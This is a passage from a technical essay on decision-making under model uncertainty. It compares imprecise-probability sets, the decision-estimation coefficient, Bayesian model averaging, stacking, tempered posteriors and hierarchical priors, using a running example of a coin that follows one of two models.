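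Vallinder then suggests that an agent could learn if its set contained only beta priors whose α and β are within a factor m of each other, but this condition doesn't seem to be enough. With m = 9, the set still includes the prior in the example. For any number of tosses, it also includes priors with the same ratio whose α and β are so large that the tosses barely change their predictions. Limiting α + β does work, because if the sum is at most s, every prior's prediction after n tosses is within s/(n + s) of the observed share of heads.

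The evidence doesn't dictate any such limit, which is central to Vallinder's argument. He uses inertia to argue against the view that an agent's set must contain every probability function compatible with its evidence, not against sets of probabilities in general. On that view, an agent with no evidence would have to start with a maximally wide range for every proposition that could be either true or false, and most of its beliefs would be inert. The agent that knows "A or B" faces the same problem in justifying the exclusion of a weight of zero for A. It has no evidence that favors a lower limit of 0.1 over 0.001, but it can't learn without some limit above zero.

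Philosophers still disagree about how serious belief inertia is. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds the further problem that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it first thought of a possibility before or after it received the evidence.

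### Near-ignorance and imperfect observation

Statisticians have tried to find sets of priors that express ignorance about the quantity of interest but still allow learning from data. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) starts from Walley's result that completely vacuous prior beliefs stay vacuous whatever the data. Beliefs about a quantity are vacuous when the bounds on it are as wide as they can be. Walley proposed *near-ignorance* as an alternative, in which the agent's beliefs are vacuous about some quantities, such as the probability of the next outcome, but not about all.

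The best-known example is his imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, it consists of all beta priors with α + β equal to a fixed number s. Before any tosses, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1. After y heads in n tosses, it lies between y/(n + s) and (y + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, nine heads and one tail give a range from 0.75 to about 0.92, so an agent that began with no view about the next toss would now take the bet at 0.6.

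Piatti and colleagues show that this success depends on observations being free of error. Suppose the agent wants to know how common a disease is, and can observe only test results, which may include false positives and false negatives. If 100 people test negative and the test is perfect, the model with s = 2 gives the next person a probability of illness between 0 and 0.02. If the test has an error rate of 1%, or any other rate above zero, the range is still from 0 to 1.

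With a 1% error rate, the hypothesis that everybody is ill gives 100 negative results a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Because this probability is tiny but positive, a prior sufficiently concentrated near that hypothesis barely changes after the results, and the near-ignorance set contains such priors. More generally, Piatti and colleagues prove that if the probability of the data is positive and continuous across all parameter values, every quantity with vacuous bounds before the data has vacuous bounds afterwards. By contrast, an agent with a single, reasonably spread-out prior would draw almost the same conclusions from a perfect test as from one that errs once in a million cases.

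The coin with two models has the same problem, because B gives every sequence of tosses a positive probability. If the coin had either two heads or two tails, the first toss would be impossible under one of the models, and that model would be removed from the set. An agent with the whole sequence-level hull can therefore learn from data that are impossible under one of the models, but not from data that are only very unlikely under it.

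### Dilation and rectangularity

New evidence can also make a set of probabilities less informative. *Dilation* occurs when the bounds on an event's probability become strictly wider whatever the agent observes. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) examines when this happens.

Hibshman and Weninger give an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. Before either toss, the probability that the two results match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for every p. The probability of a match becomes p if the first coin lands heads and 1 − p if it lands tails. In both cases, the range for this probability widens from exactly one half to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

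A worst-case agent that updates in this way can make trades that are certain to lose money. Before the tosses, it will pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coins match, because the ticket's lower expectation is 0.5. After the first toss, the lower expectation is 0, so the agent will sell the ticket for 0.1. It loses 0.3 whichever way the first coin landed, and would have been better off not looking at the coin. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

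In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition that prevents such reversals. A set of distributions is *rectangular* if its members can be cut and recombined over time. If we take the probabilities for the next observation from one member, and the probabilities for everything afterwards from other members, possibly a different one for each observation, the result must also be in the set. The lower expectation L(f) of a quantity f can then be computed one step at a time:

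L(f) = the minimum, over the distributions of the next observation, of the expected value of L(f | that observation)

Here L(f | that observation) is the lower expectation after the agent updates every member of the set. The formula implies that a plan that is best at the start remains best as observations come in. It also allows an agent to plan by working backwards from the last decision.

The set in the two-coin example is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding distributions in which the second coin's bias depends on how the first coin landed, for example by favouring tails after heads and heads after tails. Before the first toss, the probability of a match can then be as low as 0, so the agent values the ticket at 0, never buys it, and avoids the sure loss. But to become consistent, the agent had to allow for a connection between two coins that it had good reason to think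 unrelated.

The sequence-level hull of A and B is not rectangular, because a coin that follows A on the first toss and B afterwards is not a mixture of the two. The smallest rectangular credal set that contains both models is the round-by-round hull. An agent that requires rectangularity therefore gets plans that stay consistent over time, but it must allow for a coin that switches models between any two tosses, even if it knows that the coin cannot switch.

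Rectangularity doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose we start with the mixtures that give A a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and add only what rectangularity requires. At each point, the next toss may follow any of the updated mixtures, and after nine heads and one tail they all give heads a probability of at least 0.83. The worst case may still switch from one mixture to another, but the range of mixtures narrows as evidence accumulates. With the full hull, the range never narrows because the updated set always includes B.

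An agent can also stay consistent without enlarging its set by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. In the two-coin example, it would buy the ticket and refuse to sell, even though selling would maximize its updated lower expectation.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

With exponential weights, an agent can have low regret against a coin that switches between A and B. To find out when low regret is possible in general, we need to measure how hard a class of models is to learn. Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced such a measure in 2021, the *decision-estimation coefficient*. It compares the regret from a decision with how much the agent would learn from it.

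Suppose the agent's current best guess is a reference model R. The agent picks a probability distribution p over its possible decisions, and an opponent then picks the true model M from a class C. The opponent wants the agent's regret to be high, but pays a penalty if the agent's decisions would produce observations that distinguish M from R. In symbols,

dec_γ(C, R) = the minimum over p, of the maximum over M in C, of the expected value of f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ × D(M(π), R(π))

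Here π is a decision drawn from p, f_M(π) is its expected reward under M, and π_M is the best decision under M. M(π) and R(π) are the distributions of what the agent would observe. D is the squared Hellinger distance, which for a finite number of outcomes is the sum of (√a − √b)² over the outcomes, where a and b are an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. The number γ sets how much information counts relative to reward. The coefficient of the class, dec_γ(C), is the largest value over all reference models R in C.

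For the coin, D between A and B is about 0.21 whatever the agent does, because the agent always sees the toss. The largest possible regret in one round is 0.3, so once γ exceeds about 1.4, the opponent can't gain by picking a model that differs from R, and the coefficient of {A, B} is zero. The hull's coefficient is about 0.06/γ when γ is large, because the hull includes coins with heads probabilities of 0.59 and 0.61, which have different best decisions but take thousands of tosses to tell apart.

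Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, study an adversary that may pick a new model from the class in every round, based on everything that happened before. They measure regret against the best fixed decision in hindsight. For a finite number N of decisions and rewards between 0 and 1, they give an algorithm whose regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

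the minimum over γ of [T × dec_γ(co(C)) + γ × log(N/δ)]

where co(C) is the convex hull of the class. They also prove a lower bound that depends on a localized version of the same coefficient, which considers only models whose best reward isn't much higher than that of the reference model. This bound is on a combination of the average regret and its spread, so an algorithm with a lower average could only beat it by risking occasional very large losses. Under mild conditions, regret can grow like a power of T below 1 exactly when the coefficient of the hull shrinks like a power of 1/γ.

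The hull appears because an adversary can choose a model at random in every round. If it picks A or B with a fair coin before each toss, the agent cannot distinguish the tosses from those of a coin with a heads probability of 0.7. Any algorithm that copes with switching must therefore cope with every fixed mixture. The converse also holds, which Foster and colleagues find more surprising. An agent that can cope with the fixed mixtures can also cope with an adversary that switches strategically.

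For the coin, the formula gives a regret that grows like the square root of T when the adversary can switch between models. If one model holds throughout, the total regret stays bounded however long the game lasts, because the probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially. Merging the models therefore adds regret even for an agent that learns, but the added regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

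### Which classes pay the most

For some classes, merging models doesn't increase regret because the class is already convex. In the standard bandit problem with K actions, the class contains every way of assigning reward distributions to the actions, so a mixture of two members is another member. The coefficient is at most K/γ, which gives a regret of order √(KT log K) even against an adversary. Foster and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to linear and convex bandits, where the expected reward is a linear or convex function of the action.

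Tabular Markov decision processes are very different. In such a process, the agent moves among a finite number of states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. If one unknown process governs every episode, the coefficient is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, divided by γ. For the hull, with S states, K actions and H steps, Foster and colleagues prove that even the localized coefficient is at least

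K^min(S − 1, H) / (24γ)

for large γ. With two actions, 21 states and 20 steps, the numerator is 2²⁰, or about a million.

A member of this hull draws a process at the start of each episode, hidden from the agent, and keeps it until the episode ends. It is therefore a sequence-level mixture within each episode but not across episodes. With a single fixed process, the agent can learn what each action does in each state and combine the results into a plan. A hidden draw can mask the effects of individual actions, so the agent may have to try whole sequences of actions.

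The explosion requires a large class. If an agent has a list of k fully specified models, the expected reward of a policy under any mixture is a weighted average of k known numbers. The problem is then a special case of the linear bandit in k dimensions, for which Foster and colleagues bound the coefficient by k/(4γ). With only A and B, the hull's coefficient is therefore at most 1/(2γ), however complicated the two models are. An agent that knows "A or B" can guard against switching and still do well against the best fixed policy in hindsight, but if it measures itself against the hull's guaranteed value instead, it can still keep taking 0.6 forever.

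Foster and colleagues prove that merging a class of models into its convex hull does not change the information ratio, an older measure of difficulty based on how much an agent learns about the best decision. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio can accurately describe both the case of one fixed model and the case of an adversary.

### Merging only where the world can change

A later paper, *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025), studies environments that are partly fixed and partly changeable. The environment is restricted from the start to one set of models from a known collection, but can change arbitrarily within that set. This reduces to the ordinary case of one fixed truth when each set contains a single model, and to the fully adversarial case when there is only one set. The paper's version of the coefficient takes the convex hull within each set but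 not across sets. It gives upper and lower bounds on the loss of an agent that has to commit to a final decision after T rounds, and these bounds differ mainly in a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of sets.

Suppose a coin's heads probability stays between 0.85 and 0.95 or between 0.45 and 0.55, and may drift within its range. Merging the two ranges into one would bring back the troublesome coins near 0.6. Keeping the ranges separate excludes those coins, so the agent can find out which range the coin is in and choose accordingly, even though it may never learn the exact bias.

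Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, independently developed a similar extension and applied it to decision processes whose rewards may change arbitrarily while the rules for moving between states stay fixed. They group models that share the same rules and take convex hulls only within each group. If the set of possible reward functions is convex, the problem is essentially no harder than one in which the rewards are also fixed, apart from a term that depends on the number of policies. This avoids the exponential increase in difficulty because no mixture combines models with different rules for moving between states.

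Larger groups leave the agent less to estimate, since it only needs to find the right group. But each group then has a larger hull, which makes good decisions harder to find. Liu and colleagues let the agent choose any grouping that covers every change the environment can make. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) continues this work for agents that estimate the values of actions without building a complete model of the environment.

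## Bayesian model averaging over a list of complete models

Bayesian model averaging never merges the models. The agent keeps a list of complete models, gives each one a prior weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. If model i has prior weight w_i and gives the data x a probability of P_i(x), its posterior weight is

w_i(x) = w_i × P_i(x) / [w_1 × P_1(x) + ... + w_k × P_k(x)]

The agent predicts the next outcome y by averaging the models' own predictions with these weights:

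P(y | x) = w_1(x) × P_1(y | x) + ... + w_k(x) × P_k(y | x)

The standard tutorial on the method is *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999).

In the previous section's coin example, the probability of heads is 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, and observing nine heads and one tail raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.975. The predicted probability of heads is then 0.975 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0.5, or about 0.89.

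| Tosses seen | Odds of A to B | Weight of A | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One tail | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| One head | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Nine heads, one tail | 39.7 | 0.975 | 0.89 |
| Five heads, five tails | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.50 |

The agent bets whenever the last column is above 0.6.

### One toss and many tosses

Before the first toss, the averaging agent gives heads a probability of 0.7. No bet on a single toss can distinguish it from an agent that is certain the coin has a bias of 0.7. When offered the sure payment and two tickets from the second section, for example, the averaging agent considers all three equally good, although the sure payment is not the best option under either A or B.

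The averaging agent gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.53, while the other agent gives them 0.49. The difference is much larger over a hundred tosses. The other agent, who treats the coin as having a bias of 0.7, gives about a 77% chance of between 65 and 75 heads. The averaging agent puts this chance below 0.1%, since it expects a total near 90 or near 50. The disjunction "A or B" therefore can't be seen in the averaged prediction for any single toss, but it does affect the probabilities of longer sequences.

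### Doubt about which model is true

In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), Minka argues that model averaging does not work like a committee whose members each contribute to the answer, although its name suggests this. He was responding to Pedro Domingos, who had compared model averaging with several ways of combining models, found that it performed worst, and suspected a flaw in it.

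Minka calls the method "soft model selection". It predicts what comes next, assuming that exactly one of the models produced all the data. The weights are spread out only because the agent can't yet tell which model that was, and they move towards a single model as data accumulate.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of the three models uses a different circle to classify the points. A majority vote among the models is always right. Model averaging instead moves its weight to whichever circle fits best, so it becomes less accurate with more training data. He notes that this happens even if the models' error rates are 20% and 19.99%.

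The assumption that one model produced all the data is false in the circles example. An agent that knows "A or B" knows that this assumption is true, so moving all the weight to one model is the right response to evidence. Most guarantees for model averaging depend on this assumption, but the following one does not.

### A bound on log loss

The *log loss* of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Added up over a sequence of predictions, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The averaging agent gives a sequence x the probability w_1 × P_1(x) + ... + w_k × P_k(x). No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least w_i × P_i(x) for any model i. Taking negative logarithms gives

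log loss of the average ≤ log loss of model i + log(1/w_i)

With equal weights on A and B, the averaging agent's total log loss never exceeds that of the better model by more than log 2, or about 0.69, even after a million tosses. This limit holds for every sequence, whatever its source. A longer list raises it only modestly, to 13.8 for a million equally weighted models.

*Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) gives an exact version for the model that fits best in hindsight. The excess is the logarithm of the ratio of that model's posterior weight to its prior weight. After nine heads and one tail, it is log(0.975/0.5), or about 0.67, already close to the limit.

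If the list contains many near-duplicates, the bound for any one of them is looser than necessary. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) pools the near-duplicates' prior weights. It measures closeness by *relative entropy*, which is a model's expected excess log loss when the true distribution produces the data. If the truth is on the list, and W is the total prior weight of the models whose relative entropy per round is at most ε², the average's expected excess log loss over n rounds is at most nε² + log(1/W). This bound depends on how much prior weight lies near the truth rather than on the length of the list.

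Good predictions also lead to good decisions in the coin game, where the agent's actions don't affect what it sees. If the agent makes the wrong choice in some round, its regret for that round is at most the gap between the true and the predicted probability of heads. Pinsker's inequality limits this gap to the square root of half the relative entropy. If model i is true, adding up the rounds gives an expected total regret of at most

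√(T × log(1/w_i) / 2)

With equal weights, this is about 59 over 10,000 tosses, the same as for exponential weights in the previous section. The actual regret is far smaller because A and B are easy to tell apart. An agent with equal weights loses about 0.2 in total if A is true and about 0.5 if B is true, however long the game lasts.

### From Bayes regret to regret on each model

When the agent's actions do affect what it sees, predicting well is not enough, because the agent may never try the action it needs to learn about. Bayes regret gives a more general guarantee. It is the weighted sum w_1 × R_1 + ... + w_k × R_k, where R_i is the policy's regret under model i. None of these regrets is negative, so w_i × R_i can't exceed the whole sum, and

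R_i ≤ Bayes regret / w_i

With equal weights on two models, the regret under either is at most twice the Bayes regret, but the regret under a model with a weight of 0.01 could be a hundred times the Bayes regret.

A *Bayes-optimal* policy maximizes expected reward averaged over the models. It also minimizes Bayes regret, because the best achievable reward under each model doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the coin game with equal weights, the Bayes regret per round is 0.15 for always taking 0.6 and approaches zero for the policy that bets when heads exceed 70%. A Bayes-optimal policy must do at least as well as the second policy, so averaging rules out taking the sure payment forever. Under the hull's worst-case standard, by contrast, always taking the sure payment had zero regret.

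Lowering the weight of A does not change this conclusion. If A has a weight of 0.01, always taking 0.6 has a Bayes regret of only 0.003 per round, but the total grows without limit, whereas a policy that learns has bounded total regret. The agent needs more evidence before it bets, such as six heads in a row at the start.

The argument extends to any class of models that can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* states that if such a class is learnable and the prior gives every member a positive weight, then Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. This means that their regret under every model in the class goes to zero as the discount factor approaches one, where the policy may differ for each discount factor.

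A companion post, *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, proves it by contradiction, but there is also a short direct proof. Scale rewards so that regret is at most 1, and pick any ε > 0. Some finite set of models has all but less than ε of the total weight, so the models outside it add less than ε to any policy's Bayes regret. Because the class is learnable, some policy's regret goes to zero on every model in the finite set, so its Bayes regret eventually falls below 2ε. A Bayes-optimal policy has Bayes regret no higher than this, and its regret under model i is at most its Bayes regret divided by w_i, so that regret also goes to zero.

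The theorem requires every model to have a positive weight, because a Bayes-optimal policy can behave arbitrarily badly under a model with zero weight. It also requires that the models can be put in a numbered list. If every bias between 0 and 1 is possible, for example, no prior can give each one a positive weight, so continuous priors require a different argument. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the agent learns. The same proof works when the list contains convex hypotheses instead of models.

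### Traps

The theorem assumes that the class is learnable, but traps can make it unlearnable. The first section's example, in which the first move determines all later payoffs, resembles an environment that Marcus Hutter called HeavenHell. In it, going left brings no loss, while going right brings a loss of 1 in every round from then on. A second environment reverses the two directions.

If the agent goes left with probability p, its average regret is 1 − p in HeavenHell and p in the reversed environment. The two sum to 1, so no policy makes both small. An agent that gives HeavenHell a weight of 0.4 will go right. Its average Bayes regret is then 0.4, but its average regret is 1 if HeavenHell is the true environment. The log-loss bound still holds. After one round, the agent knows which environment it is in and predicts its low rewards perfectly.

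Traps can also make a Bayesian agent too cautious to learn. Suppose it can keep getting a reward of 0.6 per round, or switch irrevocably to a new action that yields 0.9 per round under model C and nothing under model D. The expected reward per round from switching is 0.9 times the weight of C, so the agent switches only if that weight is above two thirds. With a weight of 0.6, it never switches and learns nothing about the new action. If C is true, its regret is 0.3 per round forever. If the agent could switch back, it would try the new action once, and the prior would soon stop mattering.

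When there are traps, a prior always produces a decision, but evidence cannot correct a bad prior. The agent's performance then depends on whether its initial weights on A and B were sensible, and knowing "A or B" is not enough to choose those weights well.

### When the true model is not on the list

Suppose the coin has a bias of 0.7, while the agent's list still contains only A and B. With equal weights, the agent's first prediction happens to be exactly right, and it correctly bets. Its predictions then get worse because the weights move towards B, which is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy per toss of 0.082 compared with 0.154 for A. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 1,260 to 1 in favour of B. The agent now predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.5 and takes the sure 0.6, although the bet is worth 0.7.

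With a finite list of fully specified models and independent tosses, the law of large numbers makes the weights concentrate on the model nearest in relative entropy, if there is only one. Here that model is B, which is the wrong model for this decision. An agent that believed A would make worse predictions than one that believed B, but it would bet every time and earn more. The same is true for any bias between 0.6 and about 0.73. The log-loss bound still holds, because the agent predicts almost as well as B, but B is a poor guide to whether the bet is worth taking.

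The previous section's opponent, who swaps the coin according to what the agent is about to do, causes a similar loss. The agent's weights stay near the point where it switches between betting and not betting. It bets in about 42% of the rounds, always on the worse coin, and averages about 0.56, which is less than it would get by never betting. Exponential weights avoids this loss because it tracks what each action would have earned instead of how well each model predicts.

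With richer lists, the weights may not even settle on the nearest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with simulated data. Each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise. On tails, both are exactly zero. The agent's models are polynomials of various degrees, each with the same amount of noise at every x, and the agent also has priors on their coefficients. None of the models is true, since the noise actually varies, but the flat line y = 0 is nearest in relative entropy and gives the smallest squared errors.

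Although the points at zero lie exactly on the flat line and should make it easier to learn, Grünwald and van Ommen find that the posterior moves to increasingly complex models as the sample grows, and its predictions have large squared errors. This happens because a mixture of many wiggly curves that all pass close to the origin can imitate the varying noise, which no single model in the mixture can do. The mixture's predictive distribution is narrow near x = 0 and wide elsewhere. It therefore has a lower log loss than the best single model, even though its average curve predicts y badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the noise was constant, standard Bayesian inference worked very well.

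They show the failure by simulation, not by proof, and they say that whether it occurs in real data needs further study. The simulations still refute the common assumption that when every model is wrong, Bayesian inference at least finds the one nearest the truth.

### Low regret on the list and failure outside it

The guarantees about regret are weaker still when the truth is not on the list. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives a reward of 0, whatever the agent observes. The agent also sees a 0 or a 1 in each round, and every model on its list is a bandit, in which the probabilities of these observations depend only on the current action. Suppose also that a policy takes the action with reward 0 as long as the observations follow the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, and takes the action with reward 1 forever after the first deviation.

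Under any bandit model, the pattern soon breaks. The policy wastes fewer than 2.2 rounds on average, so its regret per round goes to zero on every member of the class, which satisfies the definition of learnability. But if the true environment alternates between 0 and 1 forever, the policy gets no reward.

A longer list doesn't solve the general problem. If the agent adds environments with a finite number of hidden states, some will produce the alternating pattern, and the policy will no longer have low regret on all of them. A similar policy could still perform badly for the agent's whole lifetime on another pattern, such as one with a 1 in every position not divisible by a square larger than 1. That pattern is easy to describe, but every finite-state model gives a long stretch of it a tiny probability.

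Bayes-optimal policies are safer than policies that merely have low regret. If actions don't affect observations in any model on the list, and at least one model gives every finite sequence a positive probability, a Bayes-optimal policy never takes an action that is certain to earn less reward than another. This guarantee no longer holds if some models allow actions to affect observations. For example, the observations might spell out a promise in Morse code that the agent will receive a long run of rewards if it takes a worthless action until round 1,000. When the rewards don't arrive, the observations spell out an apology and a request for patience until round 10,000. If the only models that made such messages at all likely are ones in which the next promise is true, the agent can keep obeying for a substantial part of its life.

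That prior is contrived, and one that favours simple models might be less prone to error. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied a predictor that averages over all computable sequences and favours simple ones. They proved that if every second bit of a sequence is 0, a normalized version of the predictor eventually learns this, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. This result is encouraging, but it concerns pure prediction and doesn't cover an agent whose actions might matter.

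### Stacking

One reply to these failures is to choose the weights for their predictions instead of treating them as probabilities that a model is true. *Stacking* picks the weights v_1, ..., v_k that maximize

the sum over outcomes y_t of log[v_1 × P_1(y_t) + ... + v_k × P_k(y_t)]

where each model predicts y_t from data that exclude it. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, stacking settles on equal weights for A and B, predicts heads with a probability of 0.7, and bets. If A is true, its weight approaches one, as in model averaging.

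Stacking succeeds because it drops the assumption that one model holds throughout. Its weights describe a fresh mixture at every toss, so the stacked prediction belongs to the round-by-round hull. A stacking weight of one half doesn't mean that the agent is unsure whether A or B is true, and more data won't remove it. Minka distinguished this kind of combination from model averaging.

Waxman and colleagues adapt stacking to data that arrive one at a time. They show that the problem is equivalent to managing a portfolio in which each model is a stock whose return is the probability it gave to the latest outcome. After T observations, the log loss of efficient portfolio algorithms typically exceeds that of the best fixed mixture by an amount that grows like √T, or like log T under an additional assumption. Model averaging's excess log loss stays bounded, but only compared with the best single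 model.

In one of their simulations, 15 predictors jointly determine an outcome. When each of 15 models uses only one predictor, so that none is true, stacking does much better than model averaging. When one of the models uses all 15 predictors and is true, stacking does nearly as well as model averaging. Stacking's advantage can be slight with real data. In a test on stock-market forecasts with 100 models, two versions of stacking had a median score of 3.46, against 3.44 for model averaging and 3.31 for a third version of stacking.

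An agent that doesn't know whether the true model is on its list can also average over model averaging and stacking. Waxman and colleagues give the two predictors equal prior weights and update them by Bayes' rule. With K equally weighted models, the excess log loss is at most log K + log 2 over the best single model and at most log 2 over the stacking predictor. For the coin, this agent treats "one model holds throughout" and "a fresh mixture applies at each toss" as two hypotheses, and keeping both adds little to its log loss.

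*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests stacking on models that a language model wrote from a description of the problem. The models predict annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in American counties. Model averaging put between 99.8% and 100% of its weight on a single model in each task, although there was no reason to think that any of the models was true. Stacking divided the weight among two or three models. The two methods predicted held-out counties about equally well, but with only 20 counties for training and 10 for testing in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy from stacking.

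### Tempered posteriors and larger lists

Grünwald and van Ommen propose giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule. A *tempered posterior* raises each model's probability for the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior weight. Setting η = 1 gives the usual rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior weights unchanged. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by checking how well the resulting posteriors predict successive outcomes in the data. In an example with 100 data points, it chooses η ≈ 0.4 and removes most of the overfitting. When the models are correct, SafeBayes does about as well as standard Bayesian inference.

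Tempering doesn't help with the coin whose bias is 0.7. With η = 0.4, the odds in favour of B after 70 heads in 100 tosses are about 17 to 1 instead of 1,260 to 1, but they still grow without limit with more tosses. Tempering is useful when the posterior would otherwise concentrate on a model worse than the nearest one, but here it only slows the concentration on B, which is the nearest model and still has the wrong bias.

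McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace this to what the posterior optimizes. Standard and tempered posteriors both minimize the average of the models' losses, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. With enough data, this puts all the weight on one model. They propose minimizing the loss of the averaged prediction instead, with the same kind of penalty. If the list includes the true model, the weights still concentrate on it. If not, they settle on the mixture that predicts best, which for the coin means equal weights on A and B.

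The new rule resembles stacking with a prior, but it is less practical than Bayesian updating. A Bayesian can discard old data after updating, because the current weights and the next observation determine the new weights. McLatchie and colleagues' posterior has no such simple update, and it has no explicit formula even for simple models. A follow-up, *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), derives an approximation that is easier to compute.

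The remaining reply is to add the true model to the list. Minka's remedy for the circles is to apply model averaging to a new list that contains the combinations of the original models, where it converges to the majority vote. *To select or not to select* (Riha et al., 2026) compares model averaging, stacking and selection between a small and a large model with simply fitting the large one under a sensible prior. In its simulations, the large model can overfit when the effect it adds is small, but it has the best expected performance over the range considered.

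For the coin, the larger model would allow every bias from 0 to 1, including 0.7. An agent that is sure the bias is either 0.9 or 0.5 would ignore that knowledge by using the larger model. With a uniform prior over the biases, it would need a long run of tosses to approach a prediction of 0.9, whereas the agent with two models reaches a prediction of 0.89 after nine heads and one tail.

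## Hierarchical priors and rules that keep the second level

A *hierarchical prior* is a prior whose parameters have a prior. For the coin, the lower level gives the probability of heads under each model, and the upper level is the agent's distribution over the models. Bayesian model averaging over A and B is the simplest case, because its upper level has only two weights. The upper level can also be continuous, such as a uniform prior over every bias from 0 to 1.

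### What extra levels add

Suppose the agent draws coins from a bag in which an unknown share s follow model A and the rest follow model B, and it puts a uniform prior on s. For the first coin, A has a weight of one half, as before. But all the coins depend on s, so learning about one coin changes what the agent expects of the next. If long runs of tosses show that nine of the first ten coins follow A, the weight of A for the eleventh is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. An agent that gave every new coin fresh weights of one half would learn nothing about the eleventh coin from the first ten.

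The shared parameter also makes the agent less likely to stop betting after tails. If the eleventh coin first lands tails, the weight of A falls from 0.83 to one half, and the agent keeps betting. With fresh weights, the weight of A would fall to one sixth, and the agent would take the sure 0.6.

A second level can also show how much evidence a probability is based on. Suppose two agents start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. The first has seen no tosses, and the second has seen 150 heads in 300 tosses. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation of the bias is 0.29 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Ten heads in a row would move the first agent's probability to about 0.92 and the second's to about 0.52.

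### Savage's objection

For a single choice, the spread makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected payoff. Let μ be the second-order prior and f the payoff. The agent works out the expected payoff E_θ(f) for each bias θ, then averages the results using μ. Expected values are linear in the distribution, so

the average, over θ drawn from μ, of E_θ(f) = E_M(f)

where M is the mean of the distributions in μ. This is why no bet on one toss could distinguish the averaging agent in the previous section from an agent certain that the coin's bias is 0.7.

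Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected utility theory, objected in 1954 that second-order probabilities seem to serve no purpose. People introduce them because they don't trust a single number such as 0.7, but as soon as the agent has to act, averaging gives the same number again.

### De Finetti's theorem

The reduction also holds for plans that cover many tosses, but M is then a distribution over whole histories. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s implies that this distribution contains all the information in the second level.

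A sequence of tosses is *exchangeable* for an agent if the probability of any series of results depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. De Finetti considered sequences that could continue forever. He showed that for every exchangeable sequence there is exactly one second-order prior μ that gives any particular series of n tosses with k heads the probability

P(series) = the average, over θ drawn from μ, of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

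For example, suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.53, 0.427 and 0.3593 to one, two, three and four heads in a row. These are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and θ⁴ under μ. They give an average of exactly zero for (θ − 0.9)² × (θ − 0.5)². Since this expression is never negative, μ must put all its weight on 0.9 and 0.5, and the average of 0.7 requires equal weights. Four probabilities of observable results are therefore enough to recover "A or B".

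De Finetti did not believe in unknown objective probabilities. He took the theorem to mean that people could treat a second-order prior as a convenient description of their beliefs about observable events. On either interpretation, Savage's objection applies to isolated choices but not to learning, because two agents with the same mean but different second-order priors update differently after the first toss.

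The theorem can fail for short sequences that cannot continue. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and the agent draws both, the order of the colours doesn't matter, but the colours are certain to differ. Any mixture of independent draws would give matching colours a probability of at least one half.

### How many levels?

Savage also complained that second-order probabilities lead to an endless hierarchy. An agent that is unsure of its probabilities may be unsure of its second-order probabilities too, and there is no obvious place to stop.

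For a single coin, the agent can drop the third level. If it is unsure which of two second-order priors to use and gives them equal weight, their average is another second-order prior that makes the same predictions about every series of tosses. A third level makes a difference when it connects several coins, as the share s did, and a fourth when it connects several bags. The agent therefore needs only as many levels as there are groupings in what it might observe.

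This reply does not justify the numbers at the top level. A uniform prior on the bias θ gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, while a uniform prior on θ², the chance of two heads in a row, gives heads a probability of 2/3 on that toss. Both priors look like natural ways to express ignorance, and adding another level would only move the choice between them up to that level.

### Do hierarchical priors make sets unnecessary?

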